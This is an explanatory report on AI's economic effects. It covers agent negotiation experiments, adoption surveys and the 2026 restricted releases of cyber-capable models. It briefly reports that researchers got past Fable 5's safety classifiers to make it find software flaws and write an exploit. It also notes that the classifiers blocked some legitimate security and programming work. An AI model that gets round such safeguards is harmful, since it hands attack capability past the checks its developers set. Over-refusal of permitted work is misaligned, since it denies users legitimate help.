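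Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees didn't know that the models varied, and they learned which market was real only at the end. The real one was an all-Opus market, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

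The design let Anthropic compare results for the same person, and often the same object, with a strong agent and a weak one. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
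| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the better agent was worth about 13% to a seller and 12% to a buyer. For example, Opus got $65 for a broken folding bike, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. On average across all deals, an Opus agent selling to a Haiku agent would get $5.13 more per item, about a quarter of the average price, than a Haiku agent selling to an Opus agent.

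Most of this gain came at the other side's expense. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents. The extra deals could have benefited everyone, if Opus found trades that Haiku missed, or Opus may just have reached the good trades first. The real market had 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, so better agents didn't obviously increase the total. An employee whose agent was better than other people's had a clear advantage, but would have lost most of it once everyone upgraded.

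Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked the two sets of trades without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set. This is too few people to establish that they couldn't tell the difference. Even if seven in ten people really preferred what Opus got them, a test with 28 people would detect it only about half the time. It's still plausible that people can't tell, because someone who pays $14 for a lamp doesn't normally see the market in which a better agent got it for $12. If customers can't see what a weak agent costs them, they won't switch to a better one, and the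 disadvantage could last longer than the lag.

The experiment has other limits, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and some told their agents to be nice. Prices exist only for items that sold, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price differences would overstate its skill at haggling. Opus and Haiku were also a large and a small model from the same company, both current at the time, so the capability gap between them can't be used to estimate what a user loses by waiting four months.

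Other experiments with negotiating agents have had mixed results on how much a better model helps. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated consumer purchases and found that users of weaker agents lost significant sums to stronger ones. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results. It also found that buyers' agents did worse whenever the seller had a monopoly, which leaves even an excellent negotiator with little leverage.

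The largest of these studies, Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), helps explain the disagreement. It covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product and a seller who didn't had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Among models from the same company, stronger ones got a larger share of the gains, as in Project Deal. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

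This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against other companies' best models. The buyer got 70% of the gains on average when two Qwen models bargained with each other, and 40% when two OpenAI models did. The models seem to have bargaining styles that have little to do with ability, so a firm can't choose a negotiator by picking the model with the highest score on a general index.

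The instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt stated how much it would lose from delay, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design explained. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The results may differ because an instruction to be tough is much vaguer than an exact figure for the loss from delay. Where exact settings matter this much, a firm that instructs an ordinary model well could beat a rival that instructs a better model carelessly.

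Liang and Xu found that a more dependable benefit of strong models was a larger total gain for the two sides to share. The best models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest also accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best never did. But a short program can check whether a contract is profitable before anyone signs it, at far lower cost than a frontier model.

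### Eleven agents trying to avoid the crowd

In a negotiation, a better agent loses its advantage when the other side gets one too. In some contests it can become a disadvantage. One such contest is the Minority Game, which physicists use to study markets. An odd number of players simultaneously choose side A or side B. Those on the less popular side gain a point and the rest lose one. A trader who wants to buy before others do, or a driver choosing the quieter road, has a similar problem.

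In *Crowded at the Frontier*, 11 AI agents played the game for 100 rounds at a time. Some used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frontier model in the experiment, and the others used the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw which side had won each of the last three rounds, along with its own results, but not which models the others used. The table gives average points per round over the last 50 rounds, with differences calculated before rounding.

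| Frontier agents among the 11 | Frontier agents' points | Other agents' points | Difference | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 2 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | – | 2 |

The agents lose on average because at most five of the 11 can win a round. A single frontier agent lost less than the others. With two or three frontier agents, the advantage disappeared, and with six, the frontier agents did clearly worse than the weaker ones.

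In the paper's explanation, the crowd leans slightly towards one side after a given run of results, and a single clever player can benefit by noticing this and choosing the other side. But copies of the same model tend to reason alike, so several of them notice the lean and switch together, and six who agree are a majority of 11 whichever side they pick. The frontier agents' choices were in fact correlated (at about 0.24), while those of the smaller model were almost unrelated.

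Suppose each ordinary agent follows the crowd's lean with probability ½ + ε, and each frontier agent goes against it with probability q. The advantage disappears when the frontier agents' share of all players reaches

f* = 2ε ÷ (2ε + 2q − 1).

The experiment gave ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, so f* is 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. Oddly, the better the model is at spotting the lean, the fewer competitors can use it before the advantage is gone, because f* falls as q rises. If q were 0.9, f* would be 0.09.

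This was a very small pilot, with one pair of models and one to three runs for each arrangement. The lone frontier agent's lead of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it may have had no advantage to lose. The loss with six frontier agents is more convincing, because it was large in both runs, but any six agents that shared a rule would have crowded each other out in the same way, however capable they were. The loss may therefore come from using the same model as everyone else, and a weaker model with as many copies might do just as badly.

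The researchers tried to stop the agents from crowding together by giving each one a private random number to use as it liked. The frontier agents moved together less in two of three arrangements, but their advantage didn't return, and few choices followed the number, according to the logs. A firm in a contest like this might do better with a different model from its competitors', even a slightly weaker one. The pilot didn't test that, because both of its models came from Google.

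## Survey and company data on who uses AI and who gains

Experiments show what AI does for the people and firms that researchers give it to. Surveys and company records cover everyone else, and they show that access and use have grown much faster than profit. A firm can pay for AI that its staff ignore, and its staff can use AI every day without increasing the firm's profit, but press reports often treat access, use and profit as the same thing.

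### Access, use and profit

The large American surveys don't report which model people use, so they can't show how much people lose by getting a new model a few months late. Their closest measure of access is a Gallup poll question about whether a person's employer has integrated AI. In August 2026, 49% of employees said yes (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*), up from 41% in February (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Both figures are rough measures of access, because an employee may have no account even if their firm has bought AI, and employees at other firms can still use a free chatbot.

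The best source on business use of AI is the US Census Bureau, which regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the latest figures, 25.0% of firms had used it and 28.2% expected to use it within six months, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share was above 60% in computing and publishing. The overall share was 19.8% in early May, when the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put retailers at around 14%. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. A shop that used AI only to write its advertisements might have answered no to the old question.

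Counting businesses gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms had 32% of all employees. In Gallup's August 2026 survey of American employees, 16% used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Two in five of those who used AI at work therefore did so less than a few times a week. Daily use was 10% a year earlier, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

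Profit has changed much less. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Only 37% said AI had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, and 6% both attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and called its value significant.

| Survey measure | Earlier | Latest |
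|---|---|---|
| Employees whose employer has integrated AI (Gallup) | 41%, February 2026 | 49%, August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 23%, August 2025 | 32%, August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI daily (Gallup) | 10%, August 2025 | 16%, August 2026 |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 19.8%, May 2026 | 25.0%, late 2026 |
| AI-using companies that have moved beyond pilots (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 38%, 2025 | 44%, 2026 |
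| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit (Tinkoff and colleagues) | about 37%, 2025 | 37%, 2026 |

McKinsey's survey overrepresents AI users and large companies. Nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly, and more than a third work for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. If only a quarter of all American businesses use AI, no more than a quarter can be profiting from it, well below McKinsey's 37%. The 37% is also the respondents' opinion, since no accounting rule separates profit due to AI from other profit.

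Individuals in the same survey were much more positive, with 80% saying AI had made them more productive. One explanation for the contrast is that the savings are real but small. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours, and found that users of AI chatbots saved about 3% of their working time. If half the staff at a company with a $40 million payroll and a $10 million profit saved 3% of their time, that time would be worth $600,000, or 6% of profit. But the company earns that money only if it employs fewer people or sells more. Its profit doesn't rise if staff use the time to check their work more carefully or go home earlier. If competitors save the same amount and cut their prices, customers get the benefit, as buyers of corn did when most farmers had the better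 seed.

A flat profit figure is therefore weak evidence that AI is useless and better evidence that few firms have yet turned it into an advantage over their rivals. A handful of firms could still have an early lead without much effect on the average.

### Who uses AI most

Large firms use AI more than small ones, and the gap is growing for the most capable tools. In May 2026, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. According to Lichtenberg, growth has since slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue had moved agents beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of smaller companies stayed at about 22%. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from about 5 percentage points to 18.

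Price doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap between large and small companies. About one company in five limits its AI use because of running costs, and Tinkoff and colleagues found similar shares among large and small companies. Fixed costs are a likelier cause. Someone has to connect an agent to the firm's systems, write its instructions and check its early work, which takes far less effort per invoice at a company that handles a million invoices than at one that handles a thousand. Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. The Census working paper found that 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

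Use also varies by seniority. In 2026, 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of other staff, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. In 2023 the figures were 17%, 15% and 9%. OpenAI's data on its corporate customers seem to show the opposite. TMTPost's *OpenAI 首次披露企业版后台数据*, a Chinese news report from August 2026, describes young employees as the heaviest users, ahead of executives. Both can be true, because OpenAI's data cover only people whose employers have given them an account, while Gallup's "other staff" include shop assistants and warehouse workers who may never get one. Juniors may use AI most within firms that provide it, but senior people are more likely to work at such firms.

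Differences between countries are larger still. According to Anthropic, India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States. But India has almost 18% of the world's people, so its use per person was about a third of the world average. The use of agents is rising in the European Union but still trails other markets, according to OpenAI figures reported in Hale's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'* (2026). Within the United States, the gaps have narrowed. When the states' rates of Claude use per person are added together, the five highest made up 30% of the total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026, according to Greg's *How AI is Reshaping the Economy*, a blog summary of Anthropic's March report. If use per person were equal in every state, five states would make up 10%.

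Anthropic attributes most of the difference in use between countries to income per head, and the *Financial Times* reported the finding as a warning that AI could deepen inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes the claim and the headline. A record of who uses one company's product can't show who benefits, and it leaves out people who use a competitor's. Anthropic's evidence on the quality of use is more worrying for poorer countries. Requests written at a higher educational level got answers at a higher level, so Anthropic suggests that better-educated countries may gain more even at the same rate of adoption. The pattern was similar with earlier technologies, which poorer countries got sooner and sooner but used less.

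### Whether customers want the best model

OpenAI's business customers have sent a growing share of their requests to its most capable models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, followed these customers through the release of three model families. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests per user to OpenAI's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold, while all requests grew 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The large models' share of requests therefore rose about 2.5-fold. The argument that followers will catch up predicts that this share would fall, because customers would be content with cheaper models.

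Mokski and Sarkar also compared 19 kinds of department, such as research and sales, to see whether use of the large models grew fastest where GPT-5.6 had improved most on a test of professional tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so improvement on the test accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 15% of the time. Businesses moved towards better models, but the study gives only weak evidence that they did so because the models had become better at their particular work.

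OpenAI can't observe the simpler work that customers have moved to another company's open-weight model, and any such shift would make its remaining business look more demanding than the market as a whole. OpenAI also earns more when customers choose expensive models, and it designs the product where they make that choice. The result still counts against the idea that most business users already have all the capability they can use.

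The heaviest users are also pulling ahead of the rest in how much AI they use. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. Its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of them ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. These task lengths are the model's estimates of human time, and they don't show whether the agent finished the task or whether the result was worth having.

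### Whether adopters do better

The Census working paper found that firms using AI in more functions and tasks tended to perform better commercially. The correlation was robust, but it does not show that AI caused the whole difference.

If well-run firms grow by 8% a year and others by 3%, and only the well-run firms adopt AI, adopters will grow 5 percentage points faster even if AI does nothing for them. Economists call this selection. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023) describes the same problem with firm size. Firms that use advanced technologies are larger than those that don't, but the technologies may have made them grow, or large firms may have adopted first because they could better afford the fixed costs. Selection affects workers too. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that AI users were more likely to have good jobs already. Gallup found that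 90% of employees who used AI for seven or more purposes said it made them more productive, compared with 45% of those who used it for one or two, but people who find a tool useful will also use it for more things.

Researchers have two main ways to deal with selection. They can follow the same firms over time, which removes the effect of differences between them that don't change. They can also compare firms using an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but affects its performance only through that adoption.

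McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both methods on Census data about American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profit at first and gained later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. During the early losses, they held more half-finished goods and bought more robots, which suggests they were rebuilding production around the new systems. Older businesses lost the most. The early loss is more credible because better firms adopted first, which should have made AI's effect look better than it was. But these systems were built for factories, and most came before the chatbots and agents that firms now rent. A firm can try a rented model for a few dollars, so its early losses should be smaller unless it also reorganizes its work.

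A large European study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) by Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues, found gains sooner. It used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, with the adoption rate among similar American firms as the instrument for a European firm's adoption. It estimated that AI raised output per worker by 4%, with no loss of jobs. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and were bigger where firms also invested in software, data or training. The instrument fails if the kinds of firm that adopt AI fastest in America are also becoming more productive for other reasons, such as better software generally. That seems quite possible, so 4% may be too high.

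In the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard followed the same workers before and after chatbots arrived and compared workplaces that encouraged their use with ones that did not. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects above about 1%. They studied the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of agents that can finish a day's work.

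Evidence that adopters take business from their rivals comes mostly from an earlier kind of AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson counted the employees with AI skills at American firms between 2010 and 2018. A firm whose share of such employees rose by one standard deviation more than another's had about 20% more sales growth over the period. The largest firms gained most, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. The economists used each firm's earlier hiring links to universities strong in AI research as their instrument. These firms were building AI with scarce specialists, and rivals couldn't quickly rent the same capability. The study therefore supports the theory that an advantage lasts when others can't buy its source, but it is a poor guide to the effects of models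 that any firm can buy.

Firms' own expectations are little help in showing who gains from AI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries and found no consistent match, TechInformed reports. All the studies compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, or use it less. None measures the value of early access, which would require comparing firms that have the newest model with firms that have one from four months earlier.

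### When access suddenly stopped

A ban or an outage is closer to an experiment, because it takes AI away from people regardless of how well they were doing. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. Programmers there lost access while those in France and Germany kept it.

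David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used this contrast twice, with very different results. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Output in Italy fell by around 50% relative to other European countries in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block also rose, so many programmers may have spent those two days finding a workaround and then gone back to using ChatGPT.

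The second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered the daily output of more than 36,000 users. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks during the ban, but less experienced ones wrote more and better code. Before the ban, the novices may have been spending time on wrong answers that they couldn't recognise. That would contradict the trials in which AI helps novices most, although customer-support staff got suggestions from a system made for their job, while these programmers had a general chatbot. Because the larger sample showed a mixture of gains and losses instead of a 50% loss, neither result deserves much weight.

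Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), compared Italian companies whose work generative AI could greatly affect with those whose work it could affect little. Shares in the first group returned about 9% less during the ban. Four weeks without a chatbot can't have reduced a company's value by 9%, so either investors feared a much longer ban or something else hurt the same companies that month.

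ChatGPT outages are shorter, but there are many of them. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024) that share trading declined during outages, especially in companies that had just published news. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to read the news, and held off trading when they couldn't. We can't tell from the lower volume whether ChatGPT had been helping them make money.

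This is early evidence on weak models. In March 2023, ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was two weeks old. The evidence also measures what people lose when a tool disappears overnight, before they can switch to another, rather than what they lose by always having a slightly older one. A firm that relies on AI agents to process its invoices would probably suffer far more from an outage in late 2026 than a programmer did in 2023, though it could reduce the damage by keeping a second supplier's model ready.

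### Whether organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) for why so much use has produced so little profit. They call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it has effects more than its capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but new drugs still have to pass clinical trials that take years. They don't treat such limits as fixed, and want research on how to make trials faster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued at greater length that AI will spread through society like other general technologies.

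If they are right, most firms resemble the insurer that needs three years to rebuild its claims department, and gain little from getting access a few months earlier. Several of the survey results fit this view. In May 2026, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done, though 65% said it had made them more productive. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but that most saw no change in how they worked with colleagues. Among employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI, 78% used it frequently, compared with 44% of other employees, although managers are probably keener on AI in teams whose work suits it.

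McKinsey's report puts the case most directly. Nearly three quarters of the companies that profited most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This sounds like a recipe, but the survey started from the successes and looked back. From its sample sizes, 92 high performers and 1,429 others, one can work out the chance of success in each group:

high performers among companies that redesigned = 68 ÷ (68 + 357) = 16%,

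high performers among companies that did not = 24 ÷ (24 + 1,072) = 2%.

Companies that had redesigned their workflows were much more likely to report a large gain, but about five in six of them still didn't report one. Some may not have finished the redesign. Others may have found that the AI of early 2026 wasn't good enough for the new workflow, in which case AI capability limited their gains. Slow organisations and inadequate models would both produce the flat profits in these surveys, so the surveys don't show which mattered more.

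One reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI, unlike the electric motor, can do part of the adapting itself, and some data support this. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of companies had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Among Codex users, 26.6% used saved instructions for complex workflows. Colleagues can share these instructions, so one person's improvement can spread through a firm without a training course. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people use AI for tasks outside their own occupation and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their work.

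But software and instructions are only part of what has to change. An agent can draft a plan to merge two departments, but it can't make either department head accept it, and a regulator may take as long as before to approve the result. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and most reorganisation is open-ended.

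In McKinsey's data, small firms have fallen further behind large ones in using agents, and in the Census data, growth among the smallest has slowed. This is partial evidence that agents are not removing the need for engineers and consultants. Small firms rarely have their own, so they should be catching up if that help were no longer needed. However, McKinsey's respondents answered before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, and many small firms may have little work that would justify using even a very good agent.

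## Restricted model releases in 2026 and who was let in

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and then the US government let chosen organisations use much stronger AI than anyone else could buy, which made possible the comparison that the surveys lack. Most of the evidence comes from the developers. It covers fairly well what the chosen organisations did with the models, but includes almost nothing about what the others lost.

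### From April to July

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered it only to organisations that could use it to repair important programs before attackers had a similar model. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme, lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million per organisation if it divided them evenly. In theory, firms that compete for early access end up paying most of what it is worth, but these firms got part of that value free.

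OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April but blocked some of its hacking skills for ordinary users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels of access and illustrates them with a known flaw in a web-programming library. The ordinary version won't write a working attack on the flaw. GPT-5.5 will write one for an OpenAI-vetted security team to try on a test machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, will also prepare the attack for a live server that the user has permission to test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

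On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, was the same model with added classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous requests and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

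Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing partners presumably still had Mythos Preview while the public went back to Opus 4.8. If so, the order also widened the access gap among Americans.

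The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the same attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next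 day.

By then two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The limit applied to all three sizes, including Terra. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Terra performed about as well as the public GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement a long-term default and later put the models on general sale.

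### How long outsiders waited

Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview, but how long users waited for a comparable model depended on who they were and what they wanted it for.

| Who was waiting | What they got | When | Wait from 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security teams vetted by OpenAI | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals | Between 23 April and 7 May | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Second group of Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview | From 2 June | At least 8 weeks |
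| Anthropic's other customers | Fable 5, with some uses blocked | 9 June, and again from 1 July | 9 weeks, or 12 counting the withdrawal |
| Anyone, without vetting | The open-weight GLM-5.3 | By September | About 5 months |

The first wait is this short only if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that it was, and The Decoder put GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly level with Mythos on tests of cyberattacks. But Mythos Preview was still the strongest model in late May on two academic tests of writing working attacks. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as competitive with Mythos Preview on one of these tests, ExploitBench. Glasswing partners therefore had a clear lead in the most advanced attack work for nearly three months, and a much shorter one in everyday defence.

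Fable 5 gave companies the help with programming or analysis that they had been waiting for. Security firms gained much less, because the classifiers covered their main work. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that Fable 5 would also block some legitimate security work. The classifiers affected 5% of sessions on average, but the share can be close to zero at an advertising agency and well over half at a firm that tests its clients' defences.

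Anthropic continued to offer restricted and public versions through the autumn. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted version of the public Fable 5.2, which again has the same underlying model. On a science test where the safeguards sometimes intervene, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, so most scientists would lose little by using Fable. The restricted models are also only a short time ahead in cybersecurity. On a test of attack scenarios, Opus 5.5 now scores 67.6% with its safeguards off, above the 61.7% for September's Mythos 5.1 but below the 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Security teams can apply to use Opus 5.5 with more of its cyber skills unlocked.

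### Who chose the recipients

Anthropic first chose organisations whose software many others rely on. When it added roughly 150 more on 2 June, it also considered how much damage a break-in could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations came from over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Axios, organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for a place. OpenAI takes applications for its programme, now called Daybreak. It checks the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risks, and considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

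Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes US federal agencies seeking access to the model in April, while the Pentagon was telling its contractors to remove Anthropic's software from military work. Officials then opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, citing security. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cites a source who told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials also worried more users might leave too little computing power for the government.

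An executive order of 2 June gave the government a formal role in model releases. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that, under the order's third section, national security agencies build a classified test of AI models' hacking skills, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model is strong enough to come under a review scheme. The review can take up to 30 days before release. The scheme is formally voluntary, but officials were soon choosing which customers got access. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 says only that the company had shared its partners' names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each partner, which OpenAI had not expected.

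In July CNBC reported that a new federal programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners got new models from either company. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, writes that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice. That description was surely accurate in June. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening, so it could hardly treat a White House request as optional.

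The government has not explained how it chooses who gets access. DW reported in late June that the administration had not disclosed its vetting process or its grounds for granting access to Mythos. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials finished the review framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the administration was still withholding key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

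This secrecy also gives large developers early access to the rules, so they can design their tests and safeguards to satisfy them, while start-ups have to guess what is required. So far, the rules do not seem to have delayed the strongest general models for long. Fable 5.1 went on general sale at once, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to wait only days for GPT-6 Astra.

### What the partners did with the time

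Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says that after a month about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Mozilla's work on Firefox comes closest to a comparison between the new model and an older one. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. The two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Still, the difference is far larger than on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

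Repairs came much more slowly than discoveries. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had these results for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
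| Confirmed as real and that severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

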